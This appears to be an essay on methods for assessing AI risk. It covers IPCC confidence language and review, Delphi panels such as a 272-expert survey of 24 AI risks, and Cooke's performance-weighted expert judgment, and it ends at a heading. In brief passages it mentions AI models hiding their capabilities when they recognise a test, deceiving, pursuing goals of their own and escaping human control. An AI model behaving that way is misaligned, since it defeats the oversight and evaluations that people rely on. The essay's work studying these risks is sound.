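The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, it reflects the available evidence for a finding and the agreement in the scientific literature. Confidence is high when many good studies agree, and lower when studies are few or conflict. Authors use likelihood terms only where they can quantify the uncertainty, and otherwise give a confidence level alone. IPBES mainly uses four verbal categories: well established, established but incomplete, unresolved (several studies disagree) and inconclusive (there is little evidence).

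In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In IPCC style, with ratings invented here for illustration, that judgment might read: "It is very unlikely (0–10%) that any general-purpose AI system available in December 2025 could escape human control with no clear path to regaining it (medium confidence)."

One minister could read the original wording as "no risk" and another as "a small risk", whereas the new version gives both the same range. It also separates the size of the risk from the quality of the evidence. For AI, the quality of the evidence is often more useful to know, since a model that can recognise a test may hide what it can do. The authors would also have to explain where their 10% came from. If they had no good explanation, they would have to drop the probability and keep only the confidence rating, and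 readers would learn something from that too.

The vocabulary works less well when readers don't have the table in front of them. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, volunteers who read sentences from IPCC reports took the terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the authors intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem, and an AI assessment could do this from its first edition.

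### The glacier that should have melted by 2035

A mistake in the IPCC's 2007 report is the best-known test of the claim that long review prevents error. The chapter on Asia put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size cannot melt so quickly. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on an article in a popular science magazine. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, almost three years after it had approved the report.

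Later in 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures in *Climate Change Assessments*. It found that reviewers had questioned the glacier claim and that the authors had not dealt properly with their comments. The review editors had not made them do so, though that was their job. More rounds of review would not have helped, because reviewers had already raised the objection.

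The Council judged the process successful overall, but asked for stronger review editors, a way to prioritise the most serious comments, and clearer rules on sources that no journal had reviewed. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence. In the glacier passage, a precise-sounding likelihood made a poorly sourced claim look stronger. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes several procedural changes that followed the error and the "Climategate" affair of 2009, in which climate scientists' leaked emails increased distrust of the panel. The IPCC adopted a conflict of interest policy and in 2011 added an executive committee that can deal with problems between plenary sessions.

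One bad paragraph in thousands of pages is a poor guide to the overall error rate. A better guide is a 2010 review by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which checked the 2007 report's findings on regional impacts. It found more mistakes, but none that undermined the main conclusions. The glacier claim also did not appear in the summary, which governments approve line by line.

Long review therefore probably reduces errors, though by less than one might expect from the number of comments. Its clearer advantage was that the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so investigators could later see who had raised the problem and what the authors had done about it. The team behind the International AI Safety Report could adopt that practice without adding a round of review.

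### How quickly the same machinery can run

The IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5 °C shows that the panel can work faster when governments want an answer. Countries asked for the report at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. The IPCC agreed on an outline in October 2016, the authors first met in March 2017, and governments approved the summary in October 2018. *IPCC made easy* (Climate Service Center Germany, 2023) lists it as the first special report of the sixth assessment cycle.

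The report took 34 months from request to publication, and 19 from the authors' first meeting. The 91 authors and review editors still followed all the usual steps, including handling about 42,000 comments and then taking the summary through line-by-line approval. The report was quicker mainly because it covered one question in a single volume.

Even this is slow for AI. On the same schedule, a report that governments had requested at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 would have appeared in September 2026, after two full editions of the International AI Safety Report. But almost half of the 34 months passed before the authors met. A standing team with an agreed outline could save most of that initial period, and a narrow AI report with full government approval might then take a year and a half.

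This assumes that governments want the report soon, but some want to delay parts of the IPCC's seventh assessment. Since 2024, governments have argued over whether all three volumes should appear before the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting two of the volumes, on impacts and on cutting emissions, published after the stocktake. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) presents the case for waiting, which is that authors chosen only in August 2025 would have less than three years, and that fitting science to a negotiation politicises it.

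In October 2026, for the sixth meeting in a row, governments failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7). All four options they were considering had the first volume appearing in April or May 2028, and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. The countries have spent more than two years negotiating over a difference of about ten months. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December they approved money for 2027 and postponed the timetable talks until March. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that at an earlier meeting the delegation from Antigua and Barbuda complained that governments do not normally negotiate the schedule at all.

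The powers that give governments a stake in the findings also let a few of them delay the work. A country with a leading AI industry might have strong reasons to do so, which counts heavily against using long, government-approved assessments for AI.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

The idea became popular in 2023. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a panel on AI similar to the IPCC. A month later, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). The panel would regularly assess what models can do, what risks they pose and where they might be in three years. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also cited the IPCC when he proposed the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report.

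Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers, rather than diplomats or political appointees, to lead their panel. They praised the IPCC for not conducting primary research or proposing policies, but did not mention line-by-line approval by governments, which the IPCC's defenders consider its most important feature. Their panel would have kept the IPCC's name and its independence from policy, but not this approval process.

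Governments argued about that feature when they designed the UN's AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The split fits the ownership argument, since countries with few AI experts have the most to fear from a report that others write.

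Critics of the comparison with climate change point out that companies hold part of the evidence on AI. Suleyman and Schmidt reply that a trusted panel would encourage companies to share information even before the law required it, and could otherwise compile whatever is public. Such sharing does not fit IPCC procedure well, because the IPCC shows its drafts to anyone who registers as an expert and later publishes them. A company that would give confidential test results to six researchers might refuse to give them to several thousand reviewers. Such results could go in a closed annex, but delegates would then have to approve sentences without seeing the evidence for them. Public research has gaps too, because industry funding favours commercial applications over studies of AI's effects on society, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

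AI science is also less settled than climate science. The sixth climate assessment drew on 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, whereas the UN Panel's first AI report had 386 references. Extra rounds of review add less when there are few studies to check. But climate science was less settled in 1988, when governments founded the IPCC. The IPCC published its first assessment two years later, and that report became the basis for negotiating the UN climate convention. Unsettled science is therefore a weak reason to have no assessment, though it does justify low confidence ratings and a short first report.

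The pace of change in AI is the hardest problem for long assessments. The physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment took 43 months from the choice of authors to approval. If a panel had chosen its authors in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the same schedule would have produced a report in June 2026. Governments would have agreed on the outline before ChatGPT's release, so the report might well have had no chapter on AI agents. Updating the text during drafting would keep the evidence more current but would not change an outline that 195 governments had agreed on.

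### Could AI tools shorten the work?

In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), some IPCC authors suggested using AI to assess a wider range of literature. In early 2025 governments approved a workshop on the role of AI and other new technologies in assessment methods, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. The IPCC (2025) had proposed that it last three days and have 50 participants. Buck and colleagues then set out four possible futures in a working paper, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and developed them in their 2026 article.

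The scenarios differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does. In the most automated scenario that society accepts, AI agents continuously screen new papers and update draft chapters, while the authors check the results. Buck and colleagues cite research in which AI agents let scientists complete a systematic review in hours instead of months. They expect a cycle of five to seven years to feel obsolete to people used to instant answers. In a second scenario, people trust AI summaries more than human ones, and interest groups publish rival "shadow" versions of IPCC reports from the same literature. In the other two, people are suspicious of AI, and in one of these their suspicion grows into a public backlash that damages any assessment made with AI's help.

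Supporters of government-approved assessments mainly worry that using AI to speed up the synthesis could undermine its political purpose. Negotiators need one stable account of the science that they have all accepted, and a constantly updated database would give them a slightly different one each month. Any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI also needs the consensus of member governments, which still disagree about a publication date.

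AI could plausibly save months of searching, drafting and sorting comments. It would do little to shorten the time governments need to read a draft, consult their ministries and agree on its wording. It might even lengthen the review. The IPCC lets any expert comment and requires a written reply to each comment, and a reviewer can use a capable model to produce a thousand plausible objections in an afternoon.

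## The case for Delphi rounds

Someone who objects to a draft of the International AI Safety Report has to persuade its writers, and an IPCC delegate has to persuade 194 other governments. Status helps in both cases, and supporters of the Delphi method want to remove that advantage. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. They never have to agree on a text. "Consensus" means that most ratings fall within a narrow range that the organisers define.

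Because the answers are anonymous, panelists read a junior researcher's objection the same way they read a famous professor's, and the professor can back down without embarrassment. Panelists then exchange reasons, which clears up disagreements that rest on a misread definition or on evidence that only some of them knew about. Supporters conclude that any remaining disagreement is real and that governments should hear about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, make this case for AI, where data on many risks are scarce and experts have to rely on judgment.

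In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Near-unanimity at the end of a Delphi panel on advanced AI would therefore be a little suspicious.

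### The RAND questionnaires

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment in which experts answered a series of detailed questionnaires and received controlled feedback on the group's opinions between questionnaires. The aim was "the most reliable opinion consensus" the group could give.

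Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, named three basic features of the Delphi method: organisers keep answers anonymous, feed each round's results back to the group, and express the group's opinion as a statistic. He found that in most cases a wide spread of answers in the first round narrowed steadily in later ones.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Organisers calculate the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. This is a good way to collect arguments that the majority may have missed, but a busy expert can avoid writing a defence by moving towards the middle.

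RAND, which invented Delphi, later published a harsh critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Experts' ratings may converge over successive rounds because the experts have learned something, or because they have seen where the majority stands. Anonymity hides who holds each view, but experts can still see how many people hold it. Only experiments with known answers can show whether the later ratings are better.

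### One question over three rounds

Suppose organisers ask nine experts how likely it is that a single cyberattack carried out mainly by AI agents will cause at least $10 billion in damage before the end of 2030. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Lowest | Middle half | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1% | 4–20% | 8% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 2% | 5–12% | 10% | 35% |
| Round 3 | 2% | 6–12% | 10% | 30% |

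After the first round, the organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. The expert who answered 60% had added up all AI-assisted fraud over five years, although the question was about a single attack. Another, who answered 40%, points out that agents can already break into one company after another without instructions. The expert who answered 1% argues that banks and power companies usually restore their systems within days, which limits the damage.

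In the second round, the expert at 60% rereads the question and drops to 12%. Several experts with low estimates had not thought about agents moving between companies, and they raise their estimates a little, so the median rises even as the range shrinks. Not much changes in the third round. One expert stays at 2% and another ends at 30%, and their comments show that they agree about what the agents can do but disagree about how fast the victims could recover. The organisers can now tell a government that evidence on recovery times after large attacks would help settle the matter.

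A third expert lowered their estimate from 20% to 15% to 12% and gave no reason. The argument about recovery may have convinced them, or 12% may have felt safer. The organisers cannot tell which, so a Delphi study should collect reasons from people who change their answers as well as from outliers.

### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the team, did not influence the results.

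To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people in its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put a self-nomination form online. It could track responses only for the database and the nominations. Of the 826 people invited through those two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, the other 109 came through the networks and the public form.

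The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and only two were in Africa. Universities employed 45% of those who named an employer, and leading AI companies employed 4%. All three rounds were finished by 214 people (79%), which is a good result for such a long survey.

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an MIT catalogue that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from discrimination and privacy loss to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Except in one question about their top concerns, panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

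For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. This lets someone express a small chance of disaster alongside a large chance of modest damage, which a single rating would hide. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. These are its levels for physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
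|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts. The team deliberately left the second scenario vague and concedes that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

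Panellists also rated on five-point scales how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. The team counted a consensus on these ratings when at least 90% fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, a discrepancy that needs resolving.

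### What the panel found

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity, ordered by their chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
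| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. They were the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The intervals, which come from resampling the panel's answers, show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction. The interval for false information also extends below 10%, so the count of 18 is less certain than it looks. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

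Readers also can't add the percentages together, because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems whose abilities, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under both that category and the one for weapons and cyberattacks. The team did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

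The consensus rule did not apply to any of these probabilities. The study reports averages and notes that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Its most quoted finding is therefore an average across a divided panel, not a consensus, and such averages have problems of their own.

Experts agreed more on vulnerability and responsibility. They judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The most exposed sectors were information, finance and national security. Ratings of an actor's vulnerability met the consensus rule in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

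Part of that contrast probably comes from the rule. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, because there is nothing higher. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half chose 3, so it is harder for middling ratings to pass the second test. But it is easier for them to pass the first, since "within one point" of 3 covers three of the five options and only two for a median of 5. The experts probably did agree more about extreme cases, but the two percentages are a poor measure of how much more.

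### How much weight the percentages can bear

People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its risks, to fill in a public form about them and to finish three long surveys. The panellists then rated their own specialties, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and reply that generalists would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the percentages, because a panel can order the risks correctly and still overestimate all of them.

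All the experts, whatever their specialty, could pick the three risks that concerned them most, which gives a partial check on the severity ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities was also in the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information were not. Overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but only twentieth by severity. The top of the severity ranking therefore holds up fairly well outside the specialties, though these answers come from the same self-selected panel.

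The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem. It covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which are very different events. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the lost pay would count as a catastrophe even if society were flourishing. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, and the same panellist reasonably asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

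Another expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", presumably $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, the catastrophe is already under way and the right answer is close to 100%. The panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so others must have read the scale differently or disagreed about the facts. Experts wrote these comments in the second and third rounds, after they had seen one another's reasoning, so feedback had not cleared up the kind of misunderstanding it is supposed to remove.

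A reader and a panellist also questioned what the harm should be compared with. Commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the study's authors, the reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. The panellist asked whether to count all harm that involves AI or only the harm it adds.

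Saeri and colleagues reply that they adapted the best scale they could find, tested it with six experts and accepted some imprecision so that they could compare 24 risks. They recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. They describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe. Peter Slattery says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study shows what experts think is "worth paying attention to now".

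This is a sensible way to read the results, but the team does not keep to it. On MIT's web page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That argument works only if the 10% is a real probability of a clearly defined event, rather than just a sign of where experts want attention.

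Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. They respond that the tournaments used a far stricter definition, with a threshold of around 800 million deaths. This must explain some of the gap, and they could have found out how much by also asking their own panel the stricter question. They say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, which still allows a tenfold difference. They also accept that forecasters with a record of accuracy may be better calibrated than their experts.

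### How far the experts moved

A Delphi study differs from a poll in giving experts feedback, so readers need to know how much the ratings changed between rounds. Saeri and colleagues give no overall figure for this change, and the charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* compare scenarios and levels of severity, not rounds. The team has made its data public, but a table of first-round and last-round averages would have helped more than most of the charts.

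The supplement does include comments from people who changed their minds. One expert agreed with other panellists' arguments and raised their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly". Another decided that governments and regulators were highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups, because only they can set binding standards.

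Other experts did not change their ratings. One still rated regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud and compared blaming them to blaming judges for crime. The definition of responsibility included the ability and duty to deal with a risk, so this disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. The authors chose the comments for being clear and representative, so the comments can't be used to count how many experts changed their ratings.

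Changes between rounds are also hard to interpret. The survey automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to change nothing. In addition, 58 people did not complete all three rounds, so averages may have shifted because of who left.

The written reasons were clearly useful for one risk, "AI welfare", which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and the comments showed that some experts were rating harm to AI and others harm to people, so the team left the results out of its main charts. A poll without comments would have produced a low rating, and readers might have thought experts had dismissed the subject.

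### Real-time rounds and panels of language models

Waiting for the slowest expert in each round takes up much of the time in a Delphi study. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that each expert would soon have a console connected to a computer that worked out the group's answer and sent it back. Real-time Delphi does roughly this over the internet. Experts see the current results and reasons as soon as they answer, and can revise their ratings until the closing date.

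A standing panel could use this to respond to events. After the Hugging Face breach became public in July 2026, such a panel could have reassessed the risk of losing control of AI agents within a week or two, well before the UN Panel's brief in September. It would have known only what was public by then. Early answers may have too much influence, because later participants see them. Organisers can reduce this influence by hiding the results until each expert has given a first answer.

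Language models can save time too. Saeri and colleagues showed panellists AI-written summaries of the comments, with the originals underneath. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of comments, but it means that busy experts read a model's summary first. One panellist quoted a sentence from the summary on misaligned AI and argued against it at length. If the summary had misrepresented the comments, the panellist would have been arguing against a position nobody held, so keeping the originals available is an important safeguard.

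Some researchers have gone further and replaced the panellists with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how far to trust structured arguments that an AI system is safe, describes a panel of 50 "virtual experts". All were copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play both the experts and the mediator. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence, gives an estimate with a range and a rationale, and revises it after feedback.

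A panel of language models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which no human panel will do. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and many of the same blind spots, even if the organisers assign them different job titles. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) notes that organisers also do not know exactly what information a model already has, and that its expertise varies by subject.

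Models may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 groups of people who had discussed a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent started from one participant's original answer. In the two fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not track whether they were right.

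Shao tested open discussion of a puzzle with a correct answer, so the gap could be smaller or larger in anonymous rounds about AI risk. Still, supporters value Delphi because it shows which disagreements are real, and a panel that agrees too readily would hide them. For now, simulated experts seem more useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it. For example, fifty of them might well have noticed that the severity scale had no category for a $50 billion loss.

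## The case for scored expert judgment and repeated forecasts

A Delphi panel can end in close agreement and still be wrong, because its members see one another's ratings but not the correct answers. Saeri and colleagues accepted that forecasters with a record of accuracy might be better calibrated than their 272 experts, meaning that events the forecasters rate at 20% would happen closer to 20% of the time.

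Supporters of scored judgment argue that knowing a subject and knowing how sure to be about it are separate skills, and that organisers can measure the second. A malware specialist may understand an attack well and still be far too confident about how often it succeeds. Supporters therefore want organisers to ask experts for numerical estimates, check some of them against known answers, and give more influence to the experts who do well. Where no answers exist yet, organisers would record the forecasts, repeat the questions and wait for the outcomes.

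Organisers turn to experts when other data do not exist, so they usually have nothing to check the answers against. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge this difficulty. Their solution is to ask the same experts seed questions, which are extra questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives an example in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a property investment firm estimated office rents in Dutch cities. On a calibration scale from 0 to 1, the best portfolio manager scored 0.33. The two risk analysts, whose job was presumably to judge uncertainty, scored lowest, at 0.004 and 0.00006.

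In what Cooke and Goossens call "rational consensus", experts agree on the rule for combining their answers before they see the result. They don't have to agree on a text or a number. Anyone who rejects the result afterwards has to show that the method broke some scientific requirement that nobody had mentioned.

### Cooke's classical model

*An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes Roger Cooke's "classical model" as the best-known method that tests experts before combining their answers. Cooke named it after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data fit.

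For every question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. An expert asked how many ransomware attacks a country's police recorded last year might answer 200, 500 and 1,500. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers over many questions will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

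The organisers then count where the true answers to the seed questions fell. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, they calculate:

2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

This statistic is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is 1 minus the chi-square distribution function with three degrees of freedom, evaluated at this statistic. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

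Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

For Ana, the two empty bins add nothing, and each middle bin adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.053. Multiplying the total by 20 gives a statistic of 2.1. Ben's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them when he should have expected one. Each of his outer bins adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.54, which raises his statistic to 15. A well-calibrated expert would get a statistic this high about twice in a thousand attempts.

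Chloe missed two answers but scored higher than Ana, who missed none. Chloe's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because an answer can't be split between bins. Ten questions can be enough to identify someone who does as poorly as Ben, but they provide little evidence of whether Chloe is really better than Ana.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness. The organisers compare each expert's answers with a flat distribution over the whole range the panel considered plausible, and narrower answers score higher. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores. Even if Ben's narrow ranges gave him three times Ana's information score, she would still get about 100 times his weight.

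Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. They then take a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions. Cooke designed the rule so that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe.

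### Forty-five panels

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 panels, with 521 experts, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes, SARS and falls from ladders. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored better than both a simple average and the best single expert. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert's judgments because the formula gave that expert all the weight. The simple average scored best in only one panel.

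These results overstate how well the method performs, because Cooke and Goossens scored the combinations on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Performance weighting has also won most of the later, fairer tests, which used questions held back from the weighting. The 45 panels still show how poorly a simple average can perform. In joint European and American studies of reactor accidents, the organisers gave every expert equal weight so that different groups would be equally represented. On the panel about how radioactive material settles in dry weather, the equal-weight average scored 0.001 for calibration, while performance weighting scored 0.52.

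On that panel too, giving one person all the weight produced the better score. A government agency might accept this for a technical question about fallout. The UN's AI Panel, with members from every region, would find it much harder to announce that a formula had given all but one of them zero weight.

### The IDEA protocol

Experts can also misread a question or lack a piece of evidence that a colleague has, and scoring alone does not fix that. The IDEA protocol adds a conversation between two private estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the steps:

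1. **Investigate:** Each expert studies the question alone and makes a first estimate.
2. **Discuss:** The experts compare their estimates and talk about the differences.
3. **Estimate:** Each expert revises the first estimate, or keeps it.
4. **Aggregate:** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. An expert might say that a criminal group's chance of writing working malware is between 20% and 60%, most likely 35%, and be 80% confident in that range. The protocol's designers found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are asked for, say, a 90% range.

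IDEA is a modified form of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another directly. Organisers can combine the final estimates using equal weights or weights from Cooke's method.

### SaferAI's cyber-risk panels

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online pilot on a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malware against a large company.

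The experts were given a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. They then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI models' cybersecurity skills. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision.

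The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group finished at 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both finished at 33%. The first group thought that a capable model would make up for criminals' limited skills. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do the messy work of real malware development.

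Both groups had the same information and followed the same procedure. Averaging their estimates gives a number that nobody in either group believed. Performance weights might help here, because seed questions on how earlier AI tools had affected real attacks could show which group's reasoning had worked better before. Murray and colleagues had no such questions and recommended measuring attack steps more directly, for example with "uplift studies", which compare how people perform with and without AI.

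*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study, built nine models of different attacks, each combining the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work through one model, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, ran an online discussion.

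The nine experts varied widely in how they handled uncertainty. The team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group average, which is sensible if their colleagues have equally good information. The correlation between range width and distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts. The team notes that this does not measure accuracy, since all nine could be far from the truth. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

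For the other eight attack models, the team used estimates from a language model playing five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where the two groups could be compared, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as much. Without known answers, nobody can tell which group was more accurate. The team sensibly advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

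In both studies, SaferAI gave experts equal weight. The *Methodology* paper reports that experts also received simple calibration exercises for training, but the results did not affect their weight. Performance weighting has hardly been tried on AI risk.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes using Cooke's method to weight a panel of language models' answers to exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. A simpler weighting was more accurate than Cooke's method with five seed questions and less accurate with fifty. Language models can easily answer fifty extra questions, but nine busy cybersecurity experts may be unwilling to.

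### Seed questions for harm that has never happened

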